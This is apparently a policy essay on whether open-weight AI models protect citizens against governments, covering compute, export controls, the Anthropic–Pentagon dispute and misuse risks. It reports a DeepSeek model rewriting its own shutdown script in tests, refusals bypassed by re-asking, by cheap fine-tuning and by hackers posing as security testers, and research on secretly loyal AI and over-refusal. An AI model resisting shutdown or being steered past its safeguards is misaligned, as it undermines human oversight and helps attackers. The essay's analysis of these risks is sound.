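The Nonviolent Action Lab, Chenoweth's research group at Harvard's Ash Center, reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have been defeated. This figure covers a narrower category than the older averages, but it is bleaker, and those averages don't show that unarmed crowds can reliably remove a modern dictator.

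### What possession adds

These figures cover only campaigns in which people had already begun to resist. They leave out any government that never turned to repression because it feared an armed public, so they can't show whether armed citizens deter tyranny. The low success rate weakens one reason for a ruler to be afraid, but he may still want to avoid a war that he would probably win.

The clearest examples of deterrence are small ones like the fire engine in Jonesboro, where a few armed people made a local official or a mob back down. Guns can have the same effect on lawful officials. In April 2014 federal officers in Nevada seized cattle belonging to Cliven Bundy, a rancher who owed more than $1 million in grazing fees and had lost repeatedly in court. When armed supporters confronted them, the officers released the cattle to avoid bloodshed. Some of Bundy's admirers called this a victory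 over tyranny. Most people would say he used armed supporters to avoid paying his debts, but the officers would have had the same reason to back down in either case.

Successful resistance has usually needed an organisation that could direct the fighting and govern afterwards, as well as either help from abroad or government forces who refused to fight. The American rebels had a congress, an army and French support. The Iraqi Kurds had experienced guerrillas and foreign air cover. The Deacons were backed by an organised movement and, eventually, by the federal courts. The Austrian militia was organised, but it was defeated because no ally came to its aid and no soldiers changed sides.

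Guns were necessary in some of these cases. Unarmed colonists could not have stopped the column from Concord, and without guns the Kurds would have had little for foreign aircraft to protect. But knowing that a population is armed helps very little in predicting whether it will be free or which side its armed members will take.

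## Whether weights can be made, run and kept without permission

The rebels in Myanmar could always download a gun's design, but they ran out of bullets. People who call it futile to control model weights are usually thinking of downloads. Operating entirely without permission also requires a developer to make the model, a computer that can run it and a newer model when it becomes outdated.

| Act | Cipher program | Firearm | Large open-weight model |
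|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Instant and exact | Only the design copies; each gun takes work and metal | Exact, within hours or days |
| Making | One programmer with a description | A factory, or a patient builder with tools | Thousands of advanced chips and expert staff |
| Running | Any computer or phone | Needs ammunition | From a good laptop for small models to several servers for the largest |
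| Updating | Rarely necessary unless someone breaks the cipher | Old guns still fire, though opponents may have better ones | Needs a new release every few months to keep pace |

### Copying and making

Weights are almost as easy to copy as a cipher program. Beam's terabyte of weights would take about 22 hours to download over a home connection of 100 megabits a second, and it fits on an ordinary hard disk. If the developer published a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file, someone who gets a copy from a stranger can repeat the calculation to confirm that it is genuine. A government could make possession a crime, which would scare many people into deleting their copies, but it would struggle to find the rest.

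Making a model from scratch is much harder. DeepSeek reported that training V3, published in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips, which would be more than 300 years on a single chip. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips and finished in under two months. It put the cost at $5.6 million in rental fees, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. A university could afford that, but V3 is two years old and has less than a quarter as many weights as Kimi K3.

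The chips are also concentrated in a few countries. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters by performance and China about 15%. Only 30 countries have public cloud sites with GPUs, the chips that train and run most models. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District and is mainly concerned with countries that have few or no GPUs. Those countries can realistically either adapt somebody else's weights or send their data abroad.

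Limited access to chips hasn't stopped Chinese companies from developing AI models. American export rules restricted which chips they could buy, and Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with an early version of those rules. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but attributes DeepSeek's results to better memory management and synthetic data, which is training material generated by other models. Smugglers have also evaded the rules. Gomes describes a network, since dismantled by American prosecutors, that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. Washington has since allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), Tang and Tran say they think this helps Chinese firms train leading models in the short term.

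This is good evidence that a rival power can keep making models without American permission, but much weaker evidence that citizens can, since DeepSeek had two thousand specialised chips and a government that tolerated its work. The closest thing to a volunteer effort is training over the internet. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on machines pooled across three continents, so the method works, but DeepSeek's V3 was 67 times larger.

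Distillation is a cheaper way to catch up, but a company needs access to a closed model to distil it. According to Zhou, in October 2026 Anthropic stopped letting users alter the history of a conversation, which some had done to extract the model's reasoning.

### A few suppliers, mostly Chinese

Almost everyone who wants a capable open model therefore has to wait for a company to publish one. Hedlin's examples of the most capable open models are GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all of them Chinese. He cites a count of significant models produced in 2025, open or closed, that lists 59 from American developers, 35 from Chinese developers, and one each from France and Britain.

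The French company Mistral comes closest to being a leading open developer outside the United States and China, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. At least six national model projects, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland, started wholly or partly from Mistral's weights. Countries without a similar developer mostly turn to Chinese models. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that if Europe adopts Chinese weights uncritically, it will replace one dependency with another.

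In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that the Chinese government can stop its companies from publishing weights, and infers that it didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He thinks open releases have served China well. They win attention and goodwill abroad, undercut expensive American rivals, and may bring business to Chinese cloud companies. They also suit companies that are short of chips, because a developer that can't serve every customer can let customers find their own computers to run the model.

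Officials have started preparing in case this changes. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The title of DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) indicates the intended targets. The controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of the same models through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry promised simplified licences for open-source exports and exempted technology that is already public.

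Companies had to begin registering certain transfers the same day, before the rules were final. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed the registration for publishing models openly. The releases continue, but with new paperwork. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke concluded in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing wasn't stopping the releases but was making clear that it could.

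A developer may also hold back a model on its own initiative. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a risk policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December. Under the policy, approval to offer a model online no longer counts as approval to publish its weights. Before publishing weights, DeepSeek will test the model without the filters that run on its own servers. About a week earlier, the research group Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them.

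DeepSeek will then compare the model with its rivals in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control.

- If the model is weaker than the best open model in an area, DeepSeek can publish it under normal procedures.
- If it matches or beats the best open model but not the leading closed ones, DeepSeek must reduce the risks, consider a phased release and get its ethics committee's approval.
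- If it reaches the level of the leading closed models in any area, DeepSeek may publish the weights only if an analysis finds a documented margin of safety.

DeepSeek restated its commitment to open weights in the same document, and the policy will probably delay releases more than prevent them. The tests compare each model with what other companies have already released, so a reckless release by a competitor would make DeepSeek's next one easier to approve. Closed models also keep improving, so a model too advanced to publish in January could fall into a lower category by July without changing. But the tests rely on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers, so outsiders will find it hard to predict what the company will withhold.

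American companies could fill some of a gap left by China, and Reflection's Beam is a start. Hedlin reports that some open developers struggle to raise money because investors doubt that a free product will be profitable. He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American companies that deliver open models that meet set performance and safety standards. That might well produce good models, but the supply would then depend on government funding and the conditions attached to it.

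### The memory sum

Someone who already has the weights needs enough memory to run them. A computer stores each weight in a certain number of bits, and there are eight bits in a byte, so:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often use 16 bits per weight in training, and people who run the finished model round the weights to save space, which is called quantisation. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so a program that rounds weights to four bits divides them into small groups and stores a scale for each group to keep the rounded values close to the originals. Quantisation usually makes the model's answers slightly worse.

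At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes. The program also needs working memory to keep intermediate results for everything in the conversation so far, and a long document can add many gigabytes.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Govrin, in *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*, called it the largest open-weight model anyone had released. The same sum for other models, before working memory, gives:

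| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical phone-sized model | 4 billion | 2 GB | A recent phone |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | A laptop with 24 GB or more |
| Beam | 501 billion | about 250 GB | A workstation with unusually large memory |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Two servers with eight data-centre chips each |

The phone model can translate a message, summarise a page or answer a simple question. The laptop model can work through a confidential file and do a fair amount of programming, but it stores fewer obscure facts than a large model and is more likely to go wrong during a long task. Kimi K3 ranked first on a leaderboard for building web pages, just ahead of Anthropic's Fable. Govrin adds that Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several tests of coding and independent work.

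Webster estimates that the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, whereas Muffett describes hobbyists running a model with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers. Both can be right, because a computer with enough memory to hold a model may still run it slowly. DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight models use about 37 billion weights to produce each token (a word or part of a word). At 4 bits per weight, the computer has to read about 18.5 gigabytes from memory for each token. An ordinary desktop reads perhaps 100 gigabytes a second, which limits it to about five tokens a second, roughly the speed of someone reading aloud. Nvidia's H200 chip reads memory almost 50 times faster.

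Five pieces of text a second is enough for a person with a few private questions, but far too slow for a company with thousands of customers. It is also a serious handicap for an agent. Writing a million pieces for a job would take an agent more than two days on the desktop and little more than an hour at the H200's speed.

Webster argues that Beijing isn't afraid open models will help dissidents because dissidents would have to build an expensive system and then use it on a network where the state checks identities and watches the main platforms. He may overestimate the hardware they need, since a small model on a laptop would be enough for many of their purposes. His point about the network is stronger, because dissidents still have to get what they write to readers.

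People who can't run a large model themselves can rent a server or pay a company that hosts open weights. If the host closes their account or raises its prices, they can take the same weights to another host, whereas Fable's customers had no other source when Anthropic switched it off. Sharma sees more risk of dependence for countries. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), she compares China's strategy to Huawei's in telecoms, which was to sell everything around a cheap product until the buyer depended on the seller.

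### Cheaper and smaller

Open weights may soon be easier to run than the memory calculation suggests. In 2022 the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights. By 2024 Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had passed that mark with 3.8 billion. At 4 bits per weight, this cuts the memory needed from 270 gigabytes, which requires a server, to less than two, which fits on a phone. Exam scores probably overstate the ability of small models, which can do well on familiar kinds of question and badly on unusual tasks, but this cannot explain the whole difference.

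Better consumer hardware helps too. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that fit on a single gaming graphics card trailed the best models of any kind by about 6 to 12 months. The card cost around $2,500, a lot for a household but little for a newspaper or a campaign group.

The price of using someone else's machines has fallen even faster. Gomes quotes estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. But he adds that the steepest falls are in the cost of running finished models, while the computing power for advanced training is still becoming more concentrated. If both trends continue, more people will be able to run models, but they will still depend on a few companies to make them.

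### How quickly a model ages

A sound cipher can stay useful for decades. The American government adopted AES in 2001, and people still rely on it. A cipher can fail, as the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December show, but until somebody breaks it, the existence of a better cipher doesn't make its messages less safe. A rifle ages more like a model does, because it still fires but is less useful against an army that has acquired drones.

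A model's weights don't wear out, and a copy from 2026 will translate a letter in 2036 as well as it does now. It will lack information about the years between, though its owner can partly fix that by supplying recent documents. Fine-tuning can also change its behavior cheaply. In an experiment Gomes describes, researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. But making an old model as capable as a new one usually takes another large training run.

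The best measure of how far open models trail the frontier comes from hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, which is where the four-month figure comes from. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that test as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

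AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence, because it has fewer such tests and because a model can get stuck through poor planning as well as poor hacking. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have underestimated them slightly.

Safeguards hardly affected the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers got round that by asking again.

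The estimate covers only hacking, though AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data to give a similar lag of four to eight months for general capabilities. The estimate also doesn't include the biggest recent advance. In April, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, improved more sharply than almost anything AISI had tested, and AISI warned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open models would make the same jump. If the lag had held, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview by about November. In July, Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading models at hacking.

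Open models lag only a short way behind closed ones because developers keep releasing new ones. If every developer stopped releasing open models today, a six-month gap would grow to 18 months within a year, and sharing copies of old models wouldn't narrow it. A campaigner who wants to keep her questions private could go on using an old model even if the police bought a better one, but someone trying to find a program's flaws before an attacker does needs a model that keeps up with the attacker's. Stopping releases would therefore weaken the armed-citizenry argument, which is about matching an opponent, more than the privacy argument.

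### Where a government could still act

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The files themselves are a poor chokepoint because officials can't recall published copies, just as they couldn't recall PGP.

The most powerful point of control is the developer, before it publishes the weights. A rule that applies to a few dozen companies is far easier to enforce than one that applies to millions of downloaders, though each government can reach only the companies within its power. So far the two leading governments have taken nearly opposite approaches. In June, Washington treated a foreigner's use of a model on Anthropic's servers as an export, while Beijing's draft covers the transfer of the model but not its use online. *The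 Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong article, points out that an American rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration later dropped, controlled certain closed weights but not published ones.

Regulators also have to decide which developers to cover. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. A standard estimate of that number multiplies the weights the model uses for each piece of text by the number of pieces in the training data, then by six. For DeepSeek V3, that is 37 billion × 14.8 trillion × 6, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is about a third of the threshold. As training gets more efficient, more models that matter will fall below a fixed threshold.

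Governments can target hosting sites more easily than individual downloaders. A government could order Hugging Face, which offered more than two million public models by 2025, to remove one of them. Anyone with a copy could then share it directly from machine to machine, as people do with films, but most businesses wouldn't look for a model that way. The 1990s export controls on encryption worked in much the same way.

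Cloud companies matter most for the largest models because few users own the servers needed to run them. A government can require these companies to check their customers, refuse certain ones or accept liability for what they host. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that American controls have already spread from chips and chipmaking machines to remote computing. These measures can't stop someone from running a small model on a laptop with free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which can run it without an account or internet connection.

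The most drastic option is Gomes's proposal that chips verify and log what they are running, and limit large jobs that fail the check. He sees this as a way to keep weights open, because companies could go on publishing them with the safeguards in the hardware. The proposal resembles the Clipper chip in putting an official check inside equipment that people own. But people could use ordinary software instead of Clipper, and they can't make their own advanced AI chips. A handful of companies design and manufacture nearly all of these chips, so the check would be much harder to avoid.

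Running weights without permission would still be possible. Gomes concedes that the millions of chips already in use are a problem for the scheme, and that it would need protections for civil liberties. Tang and Tran found that access to American chips hasn't weakened China's push to make its own. A Chinese manufacturer would have little reason to build in Washington's check, and once its chips were good enough, anyone who objected to the check could buy those instead.

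## Whether open weights favour citizens, the state or criminals

Anyone can run published weights without permission, including a secret police force or a criminal gang. Ciphers favoured the weaker side for a mathematical reason that doesn't apply to models, but people who argue from encryption tend to assume that any tool available to everyone will do the same.

### Why a cipher favours the person who uses it

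A phone encrypts a message in a tiny fraction of a second. Someone who intercepts the message and knows no flaw in the cipher has to guess the key. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried 10^18 of them every second would need about 10^13 years to try them all, which is several hundred times the age of the universe. If a government built a thousand such machines, users could offset them by adding ten bits to their keys, because each added bit doubles the number of possible keys and 2^10 is 1,024.

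Encryption can protect citizens even when the government has the same cipher. The NSA approves AES for American secrets, and a dissident can use it too. Both can encrypt their own messages, but having AES doesn't help either read the other's. States have got around encryption by hacking phones and pressuring companies, and somebody may exploit the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December. But a government can't read a well-encrypted message just by owning more computers than the sender.

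Fifty officers with rifles have more power over other people than one citizen with the same rifle. Weights are similar, because whoever has more compute gets more work from the same model. A model on a laptop answers one person's questions, while the same model on ten thousand data-centre chips can do the work of a large ministry.

By a rough calculation, a government could have a model read every message sent in a country of 100 million people using roughly 300 Nvidia H200 chips, worth perhaps $10 million. This assumes that each person sends 2,000 tokens of messages a day and that the model is Qwen 3.8 27B, which fits on a good laptop. A model does about two calculations per weight for each token it reads, so one day's messages would take about 10^22 calculations. An H200 running at 40% of its top speed does about 3.4 × 10^19 a day. By comparison, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police,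 employed about 90,000 people to watch fewer than 17 million.

The model would make many mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, the police would have 100,000 innocent people to investigate every day, though this would hinder them less if they were willing to punish innocent people. The government would also need messages it could read, which it can get from a service like WeChat but not from an app with end-to-end encryption. Encryption is still a citizen's best protection against this kind of surveillance, and having her own model adds very little.

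### Two cases with invented numbers

How much a release helps a government depends on what it could already use. In this illustration, one unit is a day's work by a trained analyst. Without AI, a government's staff manage 1,000 units and citizens' groups manage 200. The best closed model would let the government do 100,000 units, and a slightly weaker open model would let it do 80,000. The citizens' groups don't trust closed models with this work. They have much less compute than the government, so the open model would let them do only 5,000.

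| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Government already has the closed model | 100,000 against 200 (500 to 1) | 100,000 against 5,000 (20 to 1) |
| Government depends on a company that refuses | 1,000 against 200 (5 to 1) | 80,000 against 5,000 (16 to 1) |

In the first case, release adds only to the citizens' capacity, while in the second it also adds to the government's. The citizens can then do 25 times as much as before, but they are further behind because the government can do 80 times as much.

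Most governments fall somewhere between the two, since a company's refusal may not last, or a rival may agree to sell. If a government had a 90% chance of obtaining the closed model anyway, release would add an average of 7,900 units to its capacity (a tenth of 79,000) and 4,800 to the citizens'. At 95%, the government's average gain would fall to 3,950, less than the citizens'. The case for release is therefore stronger where companies' refusals are unreliable.

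China's government has power over several leading developers, so the publication of Kimi K3 probably gave it little it couldn't already get. A poor dictatorship under sanctions would probably gain more from open weights, although a Chinese company might sell to it. It is harder to say how much the American government gains, because an American company did refuse it in 2026.

### Anthropic's refusal

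American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive hacking and for analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that a promise to obey the law wasn't enough, because AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also thought Claude was too unreliable to run autonomous weapons.

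On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The threats conflicted, because the first implied that Claude endangered national security and the second implied that it was essential to national security. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

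The courts have disagreed about the government's treatment of Anthropic. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

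Although Anthropic's model was closed, the company had limited control over the Pentagon's copies. Lin's order records as undisputed that Anthropic could not enforce its terms by technical means or see directly how the Pentagon used the model. Once a closed model runs inside a government's systems, it is much like an open one for that government.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority of the appeals judges saw a different source of power: Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. The article quotes them as saying that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A customer that needs the newest model depends on whoever trains it. Open weights would not remove that dependence, but they would let the customer choose among developers and retrain the model itself.

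On 1 May, nine weeks after Anthropic's deadline, the Pentagon announced that eight companies would put AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). They included OpenAI and Google, so Anthropic's refusal no longer kept leading AI models out of the Pentagon. Another was Reflection, the open-weight developer that later released Beam, though it had not published a model at the time, according to eWeek's *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*.

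Anthropic's refusal had some value, since Hegseth had said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and his department kept seeking a contract even after the ban. But a single company can't hold out for long when its competitors will sell, and the next company to try will know the consequences. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. In the terms of the two cases, the chance that the government gets a closed model anyway looks high in the United States.

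In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) concludes that open weights are the best arrangement for a government. A government that holds the weights "commands the capability on its own terms", with no usage policy to negotiate and no supplier that can withdraw the model. Coin Center makes the same argument against chokepoints on behalf of citizens, and it is equally sound for governments. Grogan overstates how far open models had caught up with the best closed ones, at least for hacking, where AISI measured a lag of several months, but a government doesn't need the best model to sort through people's messages.

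Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company supplying something the military depends on can't reserve control over lawful uses of it. On this view, it would be odd for Anthropic's executives to decide what an elected government may do. This is a good argument as long as the law restrains the government, but the encryption and armed-citizenry arguments for open weights both start from the premise that it no longer does.

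### Models that refuse orders

Rulers need soldiers, police and clerks to obey them, and uprisings have often succeeded when soldiers stopped obeying. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that AI could take over their work, so someone seizing power would need far fewer people to cooperate. The danger might come from AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems trained to have a secret loyalty, or a small group's exclusive access to much better AI than everyone else has.

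Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and share access among several independent bodies. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, similarly proposes that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when the person they work for orders it. Such agents would partly replace the check that soldiers provide when they refuse orders to fire.

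Open weights reduce the danger of exclusive access. They also let outsiders search a model for hidden loyalties, though nobody has a reliable way to find such loyalties. But anyone who has the weights can remove the model's trained refusals.

The protection that refusals now provide varies widely between models. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andy Hall tested five models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios drawn from the methods of past authoritarians. Other AI models graded the answers out of five, and Hall counted scores of four or more as resistance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model of the five, complied with nearly 80%. DeepSeek's model designed a "Civic Responsibility Score" that would reward citizens for sharing government content and punish them for joining unauthorised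 protests.

In the hardest tests, Hall asked for a routine change to a program whose code made its repressive purpose obvious. All five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for instance, fixed a bug in a social credit database. In one of the very rare refusals, Opus 4.6 declined to improve code for identifying and disrupting dissidents. A ministry with a few programmers could have got most of what it wanted from any of the five models by splitting the work into ordinary programming jobs.

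Hall had not yet had people check the grades, and his test of the public version can't show what someone with special access could do, such as a company head who can retrain the model at will or a government that can compel the company to do so. Keeping weights closed therefore leaves a few executives in control of what the model refuses, and officials can pressure them as Hegseth did.

Open models can refuse authoritarian requests when they are first released. Van Valkenburgh and colleagues reproduce a July post in which Hall reported that Kimi K3 refused such requests nearly as often as Claude Fable on a new set of scenarios. That is a large improvement on the DeepSeek result. But it offers little protection against a government that wants to remove the refusals, since researchers once undid a model's safety training for less than 20 cents.

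Refusals can also protect rulers from their critics. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, asked ten commercial models for material criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech rules and 34% of requests about countries with restrictive ones. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, found that safety-trained models routinely refuse to help people get round rules, even when the rules are deeply unjust or an illegitimate authority imposed them. Dissidents may well want open-weight models because they can remove the refusals.

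The same ten training examples might free a model to write a citizen's leaflet or to run a ministry's scoring system. At present the citizen probably gains more, because she needs a direct answer, while the ministry can get past most refusals by asking for code. Hall thinks developers may be able to train models to recognise what a program is for. If they succeed, a closed model's refusal will become a more serious obstacle to a tyrant, and publishing the weights will give up a stronger safeguard.

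### More compute for the defenders

In his August essay for Meta, Mark Zuckerberg argued that criminals needn't worry us much if everyone has the same models, because defenders will have more compute and can "generate significantly more intelligence from the same models". Most people would welcome that advantage over criminals, but greater computing power also lets a government ministry do more with the same models than its citizens can.

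Having more AI agents than the attackers protects some targets better than others. Suppose a country's defenders run a million agents and a gang runs a thousand. If the defenders spread theirs evenly over 100,000 organisations, each organisation gets ten, while the gang can send all thousand against one hospital. The defenders' greater numbers help when they can share the results. Once someone finds and fixes a flaw in a popular browser, the repair protects everyone who installs it. The hospital's fifteen-year-old appointments system, which no other hospital uses and no company still maintains, benefits much less from the country's million agents.

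Attackers can also tolerate less reliable tools than defenders can. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that defenders can't yet fully trust AI in the systems that attackers are most likely to target. A gang loses little if its agent fails 99 times out of 100, but a hospital can't accept an agent that crashes the patient records once in a hundred repairs. Zhang cites an early expert poll suggesting that the balance may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

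Zuckerberg's argument about criminals, even where it is right, weakens his argument about tyranny. The defenders he has in mind include the police and the military. If extra compute lets them overpower a gang that has the same model, it will also let them overpower a protest movement that has it. A tyrant will also call his opponents criminals. Zuckerberg says elsewhere in the essay that superintelligence must primarily empower individuals, but he doesn't explain how a government can have a decisive advantage over criminals without also having one over everyone else.

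An advocate can reply that many private uses need only a model that is good enough for the task, whatever the government has. A reporter who needs to translate a leaked contract without telling anyone gets the same translation whether the secret police have one copy of the model or a million. The same is true of someone who wants advice about an arrest or an illegal abortion. In these cases a model works rather like a cipher, and the user doesn't need parity with the government. The reply fails when the two sides compete directly, as when the reporter has to be heard over the government's propaganda.

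Another reply is that other large organisations, such as courts, newspapers, universities, opposition parties and regional governments, could run open models on a scale that no household could. American companies own far more AI compute than the Pentagon does, and eWeek reported that the Pentagon's new deals rely partly on Amazon's and Microsoft's servers. A company could refuse to rent servers for an unlawful purpose even if the model was free. These limits on the state are strongest in a country where independent institutions survive, and they are weaker for jobs like reading messages, which need only a few hundred chips.

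### Harm to other people

A cipher mostly harms third parties by hiding what criminals do, but it can also be used as a weapon. In a ransomware attack, a gang encrypts a hospital's files with its own public key and sells the hospital the private key that unlocks them. The gang has to break in first, and an AI model might help it do that, whereas a cipher doesn't.

Guns do more direct harm, and that harm is easier to count. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recorded 46,728 gun deaths in the United States in 2023, including about 27,300 suicides and 17,900 murders. The toll is fairly steady, and there is a limit to how many people one person with guns can kill. The deadliest shooting by a lone gunman in American history, in Las Vegas in 2017, killed 60 people.

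Nobody has a comparable count for open weights. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. Much of that evidence comes from the AI companies' own security teams. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic discovered hackers using Claude to target about 30 organisations, and believed they were working for the Chinese state. The hackers told Claude that it was doing legitimate security tests, and it carried out most of the work. A few of the attacks succeeded before Anthropic closed the accounts and warned the victims.

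That case shows that a closed model's safeguards can fail badly, but also that a company can close accounts and report misuse when it sees it. If the hackers had run an open model on their own servers, there would have been no accounts to close and quite possibly no report. The small number of documented attacks with open weights is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

Defenders do benefit, but not all of the benefits depend on open weights. In August 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of a contest in which seven teams' AI systems searched widely used programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 77% of the planted flaws and repaired 61%, and also found 18 real ones. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had given the teams free use of their closed models. Open weights matter more when closed models refuse a defender's requests, as Hugging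 Face found when it turned to GLM 5.2.

Biological weapons are the largest worry and the one with the least evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. Such safeguards are of little use to open-weight developers. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested what malicious users could do with it. Zhang reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, and that the leading models were within five points of the company's estimate for human experts. Other open models did about as well, so OpenAI judged the added risk to be small and released the model.

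This reasoning compares a new model with what people can already get. It is sensible for any single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is free to download. But a series of small additions can become a large one, with no single developer responsible for it. A written test also can't measure everything a novice would have to get right in a laboratory.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, a 2025 LessWrong post, guesses that open models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. It takes Covid's death toll as around 30 million and supposes that such models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic on that scale by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1% would mean 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.3%,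 or deadlier diseases.

The post describes the guess as very uncertain. It depends heavily on how many reasonably competent people want to start a pandemic, and there may be hardly any. It also assumes that closed models would have good safeguards. Still, 100,000 is more than twice the number of Americans killed by guns each year, and the deaths would be spread much less evenly. Most years would have few or none, and then one might have millions. A country can respond to its gun deaths by changing the law. Zuckerberg proposes to treat biology the same way, adjusting the strategy if harmful examples begin to appear, but by then nobody could withdraw the weights.

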